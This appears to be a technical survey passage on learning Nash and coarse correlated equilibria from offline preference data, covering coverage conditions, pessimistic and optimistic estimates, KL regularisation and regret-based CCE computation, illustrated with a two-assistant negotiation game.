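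Win probabilities could still serve as payoffs there, but the set of equilibria would be different. Each assistant's payoff would be the probability that annotators for its user prefer the outcome to a collapse of the talks. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, assistant 1 receives 0.711 in IC, 0.646 in CC, 0.550 in CI and 0.5 in II. It therefore gains 0.065 by insisting against a conceding opponent and loses 0.050 by insisting against an insisting one. The ratio of gain to loss is 1.3, lower than the 1.5 for the rewards because the logistic curve flattens towards the top. A policy that puts 27 per cent on CC and 36.5 per cent on each of IC and CI is a CCE for these win probabilities, but not for the underlying rewards.

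## Which comparisons the dataset must contain

Repeated comparisons make an estimated payoff difference more precise, but only for outcomes that appear in the log. A log that contains only equilibrium play leaves out outcomes that matter for the exploitability gap, because a deviation may lead to an outcome that equilibrium play never produces.

To confirm that IC is an equilibrium of the negotiation, a learner needs two sets of labels. Assistant 1 could change the outcome to CC by conceding, so the learner needs user 1's labels on IC against CC. Assistant 2 could change it to II by insisting, so the learner also needs user 2's labels on IC against II. It needs no data on CI, because both assistants would have to change their behaviour to get there from IC.

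The saving grows quickly with the number of players. Five players with ten responses each have 100,000 joint outcomes. If every player always gives the same response in equilibrium, each has nine alternatives, so the log must contain only 46 outcomes, the equilibrium and the 45 in which one player deviates. Comparing each deviation with the equilibrium about 400 times, which gave a standard error of 0.1 in the negotiation, takes 18,000 comparisons. Linking all 100,000 outcomes at the same rate would take about 40 million.

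Equilibria that randomise need more data. Under the coin flip between IC and CI, each assistant's opponent sometimes concedes and sometimes insists, so deviations can lead to all four outcomes. In the five-player game, a joint policy that mixes K outcomes needs data on at most 46 × K outcomes. A correlated policy over twenty outcomes therefore needs data on at most 920 outcomes, while a Nash equilibrium in which every player randomises over all ten responses needs data on all 100,000.

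### Why equilibrium data are not enough

When only one model is being trained, data covering the optimal policy are enough, because the learner can treat every response outside the dataset as bad and still do about as well as that policy. In a game, treating missing responses as bad doesn't establish an equilibrium, because a player may still profit by deviating to one of them.

Zhang and colleagues prove this with two small games. Each of two players chooses A or B, and player 2 wants to minimize player 1's reward. Player 1's choice comes first in each outcome.

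| Outcome | Player 1's reward in game 1 | Player 1's reward in game 2 | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| BB | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| AB | 1 | 0 | No |
| BA | 0 | 1 | No |

In game 1, each player does better with A whatever the other does, so AA is the only equilibrium. In game 2, each does better with B whatever the other does, so BB is the only equilibrium. The log covers both AA and BB, but annotators comparing the two choose at random in either game, so we can't tell from the labels which game produced them.

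Let p and q be the probabilities with which the learned policy makes players 1 and 2 choose A. Its gap is 1 − (p + q)/2 in game 1 and (p + q)/2 in game 2. The two gaps add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, however long the log is. Zhang and colleagues state the result for Nash equilibria. It also holds for CCEs, because the players' own rewards cancel when their terms in the gap are added, and correlation between their choices doesn't affect the gap.

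The proof of the general result is a reduction. Anyone with a log of actual rewards can turn it into a preference log by drawing each label with its Bradley–Terry probability. An algorithm that found equilibria from preference logs with a given coverage could therefore find them from reward logs with the same coverage. Earlier work had already shown that this is impossible when the reward log covers only the equilibrium, so it is also impossible for preference logs with that coverage.

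*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) gives a sharper counterexample, using two games that have the same rewards in three of their four outcomes. In the fourth, which is missing from the log, player 1's reward is 0 in one game and 1 in the other. This outcome is a single player's deviation away from the equilibrium of each game. Without data on this outcome, every algorithm has a gap of at least 0.25 in at least one of the games. Data on all one-player deviations are therefore necessary in the sense that no weaker coverage condition works for every game. A particular game may need less coverage, for instance if its rewards have a known structure that lets the learner predict the missing payoff.

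### Measuring coverage with features

The linear reward model lets a learner generalise from some outcomes to others, so Zhang and colleagues measure coverage with its features φ instead of counting outcomes. Each comparison provides information about the difference between two feature vectors. In the one-round game, the log's information about rewards is summarised by the matrix

$$\Sigma^r = \lambda I + \sum_{k=1}^n \big(\phi(x_k,a_k)-\phi(x_k,a'_k)\big)\big(\phi(x_k,a_k)-\phi(x_k,a'_k)\big)^\top,$$

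where λ is a positive constant that makes the matrix invertible. The uncertainty about the reward of a feature vector v is proportional to $\|v\|_{(\Sigma^r)^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top(\Sigma^r)^{-1}v}$. It is small when the log contains many comparisons along the direction of v.

In a game with several steps, the learner must also estimate how each joint move changes the situation. Zhang and colleagues build a separate matrix for each step h, using the features themselves:

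$$\Sigma^{P}_h = \lambda I + \sum_{k=1}^n \big(\phi_{k,h}\phi_{k,h}^\top + \phi'_{k,h}\phi_{k,h}'^{\top}\big).$$

The two kinds of matrix differ because each record contains the transitions in both trajectories, but the only information it gives about rewards is which trajectory had the higher total. If the two trajectories in every record had the same features, the dataset could contain plenty of information about transitions and none about rewards.

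Let $U(\pi)$ be the expected sum of the reward and transition uncertainties along a trajectory produced by π. For a target equilibrium $\pi^*$, Zhang and colleagues define three levels of coverage:

- **Single-policy coverage** means that $U(\pi^*)$ is small.
- **Unilateral coverage** means that $\max_{i,\pi_i} U(\pi_i \times \pi^*_{-i})$ is small, so the log covers every deviation by one player.
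- **Uniform coverage** means that $\max_\pi U(\pi)$ is small, so the log covers every joint policy.

With preference data, how the outcomes are paired also matters. Suppose a log for the negotiation compares only IC with CI and CC with II. All four outcomes appear, and if the log recorded rewards, coverage would be uniform. But the labels give no information about the difference between IC and CC, which the learner needs to check whether assistant 1 would rather concede. More of the same comparisons wouldn't provide it, because the feature difference between IC and CC isn't a combination of the two differences in the log.

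The definition of U is flawed when every outcome has its own feature, as in Zhang and colleagues' counterexample, because it includes uncertainty that has no effect on the equilibria. The entries of every feature difference then sum to zero, so the comparisons provide no information about a shift that raises all rewards equally. With four outcomes, this keeps the reward uncertainty of each one at or above $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$ however long the log is. One way to fix this in the one-round game is to choose a baseline outcome for each prompt and subtract its features from those of every outcome. The comparisons stay the same, and the uncertainty can fall to zero for every outcome that a chain of comparisons links to the baseline.

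### Why unilateral coverage is enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that a log with unilateral coverage of a Nash equilibrium is enough to find an approximate one. They adapt a method that Cui and Du (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*, developed for logs with rewards. The learner computes the largest gap plausible given the data for each candidate policy, then chooses the policy for which this value is smallest.

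At a Nash equilibrium $\pi^*$ the true gap is zero, so the largest plausible gap there comes entirely from uncertainty about $\pi^*$ and its deviations. The chosen policy $\hat\pi$ has a figure at least as small. In the one-round game this gives, with high probability,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi) \le 4m\,C_r \max_{i,\pi_i}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;a\sim\pi_i\times\pi^*_{-i}}\big[\|\phi(x,a)\|_{(\Sigma^r)^{-1}}\big],$$

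where $C_r$ grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. Zhang and colleagues leave out the factor m, but their proof adds one such term per player. With several steps, the bound gains a similar term for the transitions.

The argument also works for a CCE if the dataset covers both the correlated policy and deviations from it. It doesn't provide a practical algorithm, because the learner has to search through all candidate policies.

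### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

The original definitions of coverage used probabilities instead of features. For a joint policy π in the one-round game, Cui and Du's unilateral coefficient is

$$C(\pi) = \max_{i,\,\pi_i',\,x,\,a} \frac{\rho(x)\,(\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i})(a \mid x)}{\mu(x,a)},$$

where μ is again the distribution of logged prompts and outcomes. The coefficient is infinite if the log can never contain an outcome that some one-player deviation reaches. Cui and Du introduced it for two-player zero-sum games. Working at the same time, Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, found a matching condition for zero-sum games with linear features. They called it low relative uncertainty and proved that it is both necessary and sufficient. The feature-based definitions for preference data build on theirs.

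In their paper on general-sum games, Cui and Du showed that the gap shrinks at a rate of about $\sqrt{C(\pi^*)\sum_i A_i/n}$, where $A_i$ is the number of responses player i has. For five players with ten responses each, the sum is 50, while earlier methods would have depended on the product, 100,000. The improvement comes from estimating the expected payoff of a whole policy. Estimates for individual outcomes may be poor, but their errors partly cancel in the average.

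This is consistent with the lower bound that Song and colleagues cite, under which finding a Nash equilibrium can take exponentially many queries. Cui and Du explain that good coverage already provides information about where the equilibrium is. Without that information, C can be exponentially large. For example, if the five-player log is spread evenly over all outcomes, C is 100,000 for an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

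Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) then extended the theory to general classes of candidate functions. According to the comparison in Chen and Zhang, the 2023 paper obtained a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ for both Nash equilibria and CCEs, but assumed an oracle that solves the optimisation problem over the whole class.

Ye and colleagues use a condition that adapts to the class of candidates in their game between two versions of a model. Write $\Delta = P - \hat P$ for the difference between a candidate preference function and the fitted one. Their coefficient is

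$$\max_{\pi^2}\ \sup_{P}\ \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{x,\;a^1\sim\pi^1_*,\;a^2\sim\pi^2}[\Delta(x,a^1,a^2)]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[\Delta(x,a^1,a^2)^2]}.$$

It is small if candidates that agree on the logged data also agree, on average, on comparisons between the equilibrium policy $\pi^1_*$ and any opponent. Only one player's equilibrium policy appears because the game is symmetric.

Ye and colleagues doubt that this condition holds for real language models. They cite training runs in which the trained model gave its responses, on average, more than exp(25) (about 70 billion) times the probability that the starting model did. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models of different sizes. They conclude that the coefficient "probably explodes" in practice, and turn to methods that collect new labels during training. But these figures describe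 probability ratios, which only give an upper limit on the coefficient. It could be much smaller if preference models generalise well to responses outside the log.

### Experiments with different mixes of data

Zhang and colleagues tested how the contents of a log affect learning in four small simulated environments. In Spread, agents try to occupy different landmarks without colliding. In Tag, predators chase prey. In Reference, each of two agents must reach a target that only the other knows, so they have to communicate. In Overcooked, two agents gather ingredients, then cook and serve dishes in a grid-world kitchen.

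They trained expert agents with online reinforcement learning and used partly trained versions as rookies. The logs combined four kinds of play: all experts, one rookie among experts (the unilateral data), all rookies, and random actions. A program generated the preference labels from the agents' scores using the Bradley–Terry model. Each log contained 38,400 trajectories, or 960 in Overcooked. The table gives the returns for their main learning algorithm, and higher returns are better.

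| Log | Experts : one rookie : all rookies : random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.16 ± 0.54 | −18.89 ± 0.60 | 238.89 ± 3.50 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.03 ± 0.44 | −18.80 ± 0.63 | 221.80 ± 26.66 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −20.98 ± 0.54 | −18.80 ± 0.44 | 35.26 ± 55.19 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.01 ± 0.57 | −28.97 ± 2.89 | 3.36 ± 7.19 |

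Overcooked provides the clearest support for unilateral data. Changing a quarter of the log from expert play to play with one rookie raised the average return from 35 to 222. The Diversified log gave slightly higher and much steadier returns. A second algorithm, MABCQ, showed the same pattern, with returns of 239, 215, 50 and 1 from the most to the least diverse log. A third, MAIQL, scored 17 with the Diversified log and zero with the others.

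In Reference, adding random play improved the results, and adding unilateral data made no further difference with the main algorithm. Random play probably helps because experts perform similarly, so comparisons between them produce nearly random labels. The reward model trained only on expert play had a mean squared error of 2.33 on a standardised scale, where two unrelated series would give 2. With random play added, the error fell to 1.09. Reward error doesn't explain the results in Overcooked, where the Pure-Expert log had the lowest error but the worst return. Zhang and colleagues point out that rewarding either cooking or serving leads to almost the same total score there, even though the step-by-step rewards look very different.

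The choice of log made almost no difference in Spread with the main algorithm. In Tag, which requires precise movement, less diverse logs gave higher returns, about 36 compared with 29 for the Diversified log. The benefit also faded with more agents. In Spread with seven agents, training on the Mix-Unilateral log gave a return of −25.48 per agent, worse than the −23.62 from acting at random.

These experiments test the theorem only indirectly. None of them involved language models or human annotators. Tag is normally competitive, but Zhang and colleagues fixed the prey's behaviour and trained only the predators, so in all four environments the trained agents worked as a team. The researchers also measured the team's return and not the exploitability gap, so the results show that more varied data can help a team learn from preferences, but not whether any member could gain by deviating.

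### Anchoring coverage to a known policy

Unilateral coverage depends on the equilibrium $\pi^*$, which the learner doesn't know. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, object that this is circular, because one must know the equilibrium to tell whether the data are sufficient to find it. A general-sum game may also have several equilibria, and the dataset may cover only some of them.

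The objection applies to checking the condition in advance. It doesn't make the earlier theorems circular, because Cui and Du's algorithms never use $\pi^*$ or its coefficient. A learner can also check afterwards whether the data were sufficient, because it has already computed the chosen policy's largest plausible gap, which is an upper bound on the true gap with high probability.

Chen and Zhang's alternative is to require coverage of deviations from the reference policy, which is known. One player may switch to any policy while the others follow their references, and the condition is that for every such deviation

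$$\frac{\rho(x)\,(\pi_i' \times \pi^{\mathrm{ref}}_{-i})(a \mid x)}{\mu(x,a)} \le C_{\mathrm{uni}}.$$

They introduced this condition for α-potential games, in which a single function tracks, to within an error α, every player's gain from deviating. They then used it in their paper on general-sum games. If the reference policy also generated the log, $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ is one divided by the smallest probability that policy gives any response. In the negotiation, the constant is 2 if both reference policies concede half the time, and 10 if they insist only 10 per cent of the time.

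Coverage around the reference is useful only if the learned policy stays close to it, which the KL penalty ensures. Suppose both reference policies always concede. The condition then requires data on CC, IC and CI but not on II, although checking that IC is an equilibrium requires data on II. The condition can omit II because any policy that doesn't always concede would incur an infinite KL penalty. CC is therefore the only equilibrium of the regularised game, and the guarantee doesn't apply to IC.

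The constant also has a lower limit. Let player i deviate by always giving response b. For every prompt x and every combination of the other players' responses $a_{-i}$, the condition requires

$$\rho(x)\,\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid x) \le C_{\mathrm{uni}}\,\mu(x,b,a_{-i}).$$

Now add up these inequalities over all prompts, all $a_{-i}$ and all responses b. For each b the left-hand side sums to 1, so the total is the number of responses player i has. On the right, the probabilities μ sum to 1 over the whole log distribution, which leaves $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$. Therefore

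$$C_{\mathrm{uni}} \ge |\mathcal{A}_i| \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

The five-player game can reach this limit. If the reference policies and the log are uniform, $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ is exactly 10, even though a log of realistic size will miss most of the 100,000 outcomes. If each reference policy always gives one fixed response, the log's probability must be split among 46 outcomes, so $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ is at least 46.

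In Chen and Zhang's bound for Nash equilibria, $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ multiplies the statistical error, so the amount of data required grows at least in proportion to the number of responses. This is manageable if each model chooses from a hundred prepared responses. But if a response can be any sequence of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the constant is at least roughly $10^{470}$. A narrower condition might be enough, because the KL penalty makes most of these responses unattractive as deviations. However, Chen and Zhang's proof bounds the estimation error at every possible response, including those the reference model would almost never produce.

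## Penalties and KL regularisation for responses the data do not cover

An equilibrium solver that works from estimated payoffs tends to select responses whose payoffs are overestimated, and the largest overestimates occur where the log has the fewest records. In the negotiation, suppose the learner knows the payoffs of CC, IC and CI exactly, but only three records contain II, each comparing it with CI. User 1's true reward is 0 for II and 0.2 for CI, so there is a 43 per cent chance that at least two of the three labels favour II. User 2's true reward is 0 for II and 0.9 for CI, so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one label favours II, which is enough to raise the estimated reward for II just above the 0.2 that user 2 gets in IC. If the labels are independent, both errors occur in more than a quarter of such logs. In the estimated game, insisting is then better for each assistant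 whatever the other does, so II is the only equilibrium. Both assistants insist and the talks collapse, although either could have gained 0.2 by conceding alone.

More responses make the problem worse. Suppose a player has 1,000 responses that are all worth 0.5, and estimates from the log have a standard error of 0.01 for 990 of them and 0.2 for the other ten. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.53 among the 990 and about 0.81 among the ten, so a solver that maximises the estimated payoff will almost always choose one of the ten.

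In a game, a policy can also look like an equilibrium because the learner has underestimated the payoff from a deviation. A correction therefore has to account for both overestimates and underestimates.

### An optimistic deviation and a pessimistic policy

Pessimism means lowering estimated payoffs where the data are sparse. Cui and Du use it for the policy under evaluation and use its opposite, optimism, for deviations. They believe theirs was the first offline learning algorithm to use optimism. The method is simplest to follow in a one-round game with a single prompt and a log of rewards. With preference labels, the feature-based uncertainty described earlier replaces the counts from the log.

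Let $n(a)$ be the number of times outcome a appears in the log and $\hat r_i(a)$ player i's average logged reward for it, set to zero if a never appears. The learner first computes a margin of error for the value of a whole policy:

$$w(\pi) = \kappa\sqrt{\sum_{a:\,n(a)>0} \frac{\pi(a)^2}{n(a)}},$$

where κ grows with the number of candidate policies and the required confidence. (Cui and Du add a smaller term of order 1/n.) Squaring the probabilities lets independent errors average out. For a policy spread evenly over 100 outcomes with 100 records each, the square root is 0.01, while adding up a separate margin for each outcome would give 0.1.

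The learner then computes a low estimate of what player i gets by following π:

$$\underline{V}_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\hat r_i(a)] - w(\pi).$$

An outcome that never appears in the log counts as zero, the worst possible reward. For deviations it counts as one, the best possible reward, and the margin is added:

$$\overline{V}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \max_{b_i}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[\hat r_i(b_i,a_{-i}) + \mathbf{1}\{n(b_i,a_{-i})=0\}\big] + w(b_i\times\pi_{-i})\Big\}.$$

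Checking single responses $b_i$ is enough, because w is convex and a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of policies. Both estimates are clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Finally, the learner searches for the policy with the smallest value of

$$S(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^m \big(\overline{V}_i(\pi_{-i}) - \underline{V}_i(\pi)\big).$$

Cui and Du call S a surrogate for the gap. With high probability, the margins hold for all candidate policies at once. When they do, $\overline{V}_i$ is at least the true value of player i's best deviation and $\underline{V}_i$ is at most the true value of following π, so S(π) is at least the true gap. Any policy the search returns with a low S therefore has a low gap. S consists only of small margins at an equilibrium that the log covers well, so the minimum of S is small too.

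Suppose the estimates in the negotiation happen to be correct and every margin is 0.05. The table compares two policies, with and without records of II.

| Log | Policy | Assistant 1's term | Assistant 2's term | S | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| II missing | IC | 0.95 − 0.85 | 1 − 0.15 | 0.95 | 0 |
| II missing | CC | 0.95 − 0.55 | 0.95 − 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| II included | IC | 0.95 − 0.85 | 0.25 − 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 |
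| II included | CC | 0.95 − 0.55 | 0.95 − 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.6 |

If II is missing from the log, the learner cannot rule out that assistant 2 would gain a lot by insisting when assistant 1 also insists, so IC scores badly. No product policy scores better than CC, and the search returns CC even though it is far from an equilibrium. The score of 0.80 at least shows that the guarantee is weak. If the log includes II, the search returns one of the three Nash equilibria.

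### Why the search is hard

Computing S for one policy is quick, but finding the policy that minimises it may require trying every candidate. If the log were large enough for all the margins to vanish, S would equal the true gap, and any product policy that minimised it would be an exact Nash equilibrium. Cui and Du point out that the difficulty therefore matches the PPAD-hardness of finding such an equilibrium.

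Two-player zero-sum games are easier because each player can limit its losses without knowing which equilibrium the other is playing. Zhong and colleagues build a pessimistic value estimate for each player, solve the two resulting games, and take each player's policy from the solution to the game built from its own estimate.

The search is also easier for a CCE in a one-round game. Without the clipping, S is convex in the joint probabilities, so a standard convex solver can minimise it. But the solver needs a variable for every joint outcome, as does the linear program for an exact CCE. The margins must also hold for every correlated policy, which makes κ larger. For games with several steps, Cui and Du leave efficient algorithms for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria as an open problem.

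Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, restate that open problem, although their version of the method covers all three kinds of equilibrium. They keep every candidate function that fits the logged data almost as well as the best one, instead of computing a margin from counts. The optimistic value is the highest that any of these functions predicts, and the pessimistic value is the lowest.

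Their bound can also require less data than unilateral coverage suggests. In their example, a three-by-three game, any player who deviates from the equilibrium loses 0.25. If 90 per cent of the log is equilibrium play and each of the four possible deviations makes up 0.1 per cent, the earlier bound requires 100,000 records for a gap of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The new one requires about 1,000, because the data only need to be sufficient to establish that a deviation lowers the player's payoff, not to estimate the loss precisely.

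### The shape of a regularised best response

Chen and Zhang fit the payoffs and compute an equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. They do not use the margins or the search, and they make no correction for sparse data. The penalty limits the damage from a bad payoff estimate because it limits how far a best response can move from the reference policy.

Fix a prompt and the other players' policies, and let $u(a_i)$ be player i's expected payoff from response $a_i$. The player chooses probabilities p to maximise

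$$\sum_{a_i} p(a_i)u(a_i) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Now define

$$p^*(a_i) = \frac{\pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i)\,e^{\eta u(a_i)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a_i}\pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i)\,e^{\eta u(a_i)}.$$

Substituting $p^*$ into the definition of KL and rearranging turns the objective into

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when p equals $p^*$. The best response is therefore $p^*$, the reference policy with each probability multiplied by the exponential of η times the payoff, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

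Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so $e^{\eta u(a_i)}$ is at most $e^\eta$. Z is an average of numbers that are all at least 1, so it is at least 1. Hence

$$\frac{p^*(a_i)}{\pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i)} \le e^\eta.$$

If m players choose independently and each policy has this form, their ratios multiply, so no joint outcome is more than $e^{\eta m}$ times as likely as under the reference policies. This limit holds no matter how wrong the estimates are, as long as they also lie between 0 and 1.

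| η | One player | Two players | Ten players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| 5 | 148 | about 22,000 | about 5 × 10²¹ |

Suppose a worthless response has reference probability 0.001 and the learner mistakenly estimates its payoff as 1, while every other response has an estimated payoff of 0.5. Without a penalty, the player would always choose the worthless response. With η = 1, the player chooses it 0.16 per cent of the time. With η = 20, which makes the penalty weaker, the player chooses it 96 per cent of the time, almost as often as with no penalty.

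The limit of $e^{\eta m}$ doesn't apply to every regularised CCE. If both reference policies concede half the time, the coin flip between IC and CI is a regularised CCE for any η, because it incurs no penalty. It makes IC twice as likely as the reference policies do, and this factor of 2 exceeds $e^{2\eta}$ when η is below about 0.35. Chen and Zhang's result relies on how their algorithm constructs a CCE, which is by averaging many product policies, each with the exponential form above. Each of these policies stays within the limit, so their average does too.

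### What the penalty does not know about the data

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, describe the effect as implicit pessimism, since a response that the reference policy almost never gives will stay rare whatever its estimated payoff. The comparison is only partly right, because Cui and Du's margins shrink as records accumulate, while the KL penalty does not depend on how often an outcome appears in the log. The penalty therefore protects against errors from sparse data only where the outcomes that are rare in the log are also rare under the reference policy.

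Suppose both reference policies concede half the time, but the log has so few records of II that the learner estimates its payoff as 1 for both assistants. Without a penalty, both always insist. With η = 1, each insists 65 per cent of the time in equilibrium, and the talks collapse 42 per cent of the time. With correct payoffs, these figures would be 51 and 26 per cent. The penalty reduces the damage, but the error still matters because the reference policies produce II a quarter of the time.

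For this reason Chen and Zhang also need their condition on coverage of one-player deviations from the reference policies.

### Zero-sum and potential games

Three related papers from 2026 apply the same idea to games with more structure, and all aim for an error that shrinks as 1/n. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studies two-player, one-round zero-sum games. Ye and colleagues had obtained a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ in this setting using pessimism. Without pessimism, the new bound is of order $(\eta+\eta^3)C/n$, where C measures coverage of one-player deviations from the equilibrium. The proof shows that the distance between the learned policy and the true equilibrium is at most 2η times the estimation error on those deviations. The loss grows only with the square of that distance, so an estimation error of order $1/\sqrt n$ gives a loss of order 1/n. The bound has no exponential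 factor because the zero-sum structure removes the need to compare the learned policy with the reference. An iterative version adds an optimisation error of order $\eta/\sqrt T$ after T iterations.

Chen and colleagues extend the approach to zero-sum games with H steps, and state a bound of order $(\eta H^5+\eta^3H^9)C/n$, plus $\eta H^4/\sqrt T$ for the iterative version. However, their theorem assumes that

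$$\eta \le \frac{1}{4H^2\big(1+\eta^{-1}\ln(1/\alpha)\big)},$$

where α is the smallest positive probability in the reference policies. Multiplying out gives $\eta+\ln(1/\alpha)\le 1/(4H^2)$, and the right-hand side is at most 0.25. If a reference policy ever randomises, α is at most one half and ln(1/α) is at least 0.69, so the condition fails. As stated, the theorem covers only reference policies that never randomise, and then the only policy with a finite penalty is the reference itself. A proof for useful reference policies would need a weaker condition.

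Chen and Zhang's paper on α-potential games uses α differently, for the largest gap between a player's gain from deviating and the resulting change in a single function Φ. Their algorithm, in which each player updates its own policy, achieves a rate of 1/n up to a bias that depends on α. The structure helps because one can maximise Φ instead of searching for an equilibrium, and a policy within ε of the maximum is a Nash equilibrium up to an error of ε + 2α. The negotiation is a potential game with α = 0. Setting Φ to 0 for CC, 0.3 for IC and CI, and 0.1 for II reproduces every gain from a one-player deviation exactly, and Φ is largest at the two equilibria in which one assistant concedes. Every finite game fits the definition for some α, but the guarantee is weak when α is large.

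### Coverage of the reference policies is enough

For a regularised CCE, a weaker coverage condition than Chen and Zhang's will do. The derivation that follows is new and does not come from a published paper. It needs only data on what the reference policies themselves produce:

$$C_{\mathrm{ref}} = \max_{x,a}\frac{\rho(x)\,\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\mu(x,a)}, \qquad \pi^{\mathrm{ref}} = \pi_1^{\mathrm{ref}}\times\cdots\times\pi_m^{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

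Let π be a learned joint policy that averages product policies. In each product policy, no player gives any response more than $e^\eta$ times as often as its reference policy does. Chen and Zhang's algorithm outputs a policy of this form. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the most that player i could gain, averaged over prompts, by deviating from π in the estimated regularised game. Let $\pi_i^\circ$ be player i's best response to $\pi_{-i}$ in the true regularised game, and let $Z_i = \hat r_i - r_i$ be the estimation error, as before.

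In the estimated game, switching to $\pi_i^\circ$ gains at most $\varepsilon_i$, because $\varepsilon_i$ is the maximum over all deviations. Moving from estimated to true payoffs changes the value of the deviation and the value of following π. The KL penalties are the same in both games, so they cancel, and player i's true gain is at most

$$\varepsilon_i - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;a\sim\pi_i^\circ\times\pi_{-i}}[Z_i(x,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;a\sim\pi}[Z_i(x,a)].$$

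Both expectations involve only outcomes that the reference policies make reasonably likely. In each product policy the players' ratios multiply, and averaging preserves the resulting limits. So π makes no joint outcome more than $e^{\eta m}$ times as likely as the reference policies do, and it makes no combination of the other m − 1 players' responses more than $e^{\eta(m-1)}$ times as likely. In the deviation, $\pi_i^\circ$ is a regularised best response and adds a factor of at most $e^\eta$, so the limit is again $e^{\eta m}$. Under either distribution, the average size of the error is at most the square root of its average square, which gives

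$$\mathbb{E}[|Z_i|] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z_i^2]} \le \sqrt{e^{\eta m}\,C_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[Z_i^2]}.$$

Player i's true gain is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon_i + 2\sqrt{e^{\eta m}\,C_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[Z_i^2]}.$$

Since $\mathbb{E}_\mu[Z_i^2]$ shrinks as $1/n$, the statistical part of the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate as in Chen and Zhang's theorem for a CCE. Preference labels determine $Z_i$ only up to a shift $c_i(x)$ for each prompt, which cancels between the two expectations.

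Chen and Zhang need more coverage because their proof uses the best response in the estimated game. Replacing the true best response with the estimated one adds a correction that depends on the largest squared error over all of player i's responses, including those the reference policy almost never gives. Using the true best response avoids that correction.

If the log consists of outcomes sampled from the reference models on prompts drawn from ρ, then μ equals $\rho\,\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is exactly 1, however many responses there are. For responses of 100 tokens, Chen and Zhang's constant was at least roughly $10^{470}$. Such a log is easy to produce by running the models twice on each prompt and asking annotators to compare the two joint outcomes. The two draws are then independent, as the earlier conversion from labels to payoffs requires. The factor $e^{\eta m}$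 remains. With η = 1, keeping the bound at a given level takes 7.4 times as many records for two players as without this factor, and about 22,000 times as many for ten.

### Why unilateral coverage is still necessary without the penalty

Cui and Du's counterexample shows that no algorithm can find an unregularised equilibrium in every game without data on one-player deviations. The argument above is consistent with that result because the KL penalty changes which deviations are profitable. A player who always gives a response with reference probability 0.001 pays a penalty of about 6.9/η. When η = 1, this exceeds any possible gain in reward, so the regularised guarantee can hold even if the learner has almost no information about that response. The unregularised gap measures the gain from the same deviation without subtracting the penalty.

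The difference shows in the game where the log contains only AA and BB and the learner cannot tell which of the two is the equilibrium. Independent reference models that sometimes produce AA and sometimes BB must also sometimes produce AB and BA. The log contains neither of these, so $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is infinite and the new bound gives no guarantee. If both reference models always choose A, a log of AA alone gives $C_{\mathrm{ref}} = 1$. But the guarantee then covers only AA, just as it covered only CC when both assistants' reference policies always conceded.

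Increasing η weakens the penalty and brings the two gaps closer together, but the data requirement grows exponentially with η. Reducing the penalty on that response to 0.1 requires an η of about 69, which makes $e^{\eta m}$ about $10^{60}$ for two players ($m = 2$).

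## Computing a coarse correlated equilibrium of the estimated game

Once the learner has estimated payoffs $\hat r_i$, it can compute an equilibrium without more labels. The usual method is to simulate many rounds of the game, with every player adjusting its policy after each one. The average of the joint policies over all rounds is an approximate CCE if every player has low external regret, though the policies in the last round need not form an equilibrium. A player's external regret is how much better it would have done over those rounds with the best single fixed policy.

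### From low regret to a CCE

Fix a prompt, and let $\pi^{(t)} = \pi_1^{(t)}\times\cdots\times\pi_m^{(t)}$ be the product policy that the players use in round t. After T rounds, the output is the uniform mixture

$$\bar\pi = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \pi^{(t)}.$$

The policy in each round is a product policy, but the mixture over rounds is usually correlated. If the two assistants in the negotiation play IC in odd rounds and CI in even rounds, the mixture plays IC or CI with equal probability. Averaging each assistant's policy separately would lose this correlation.

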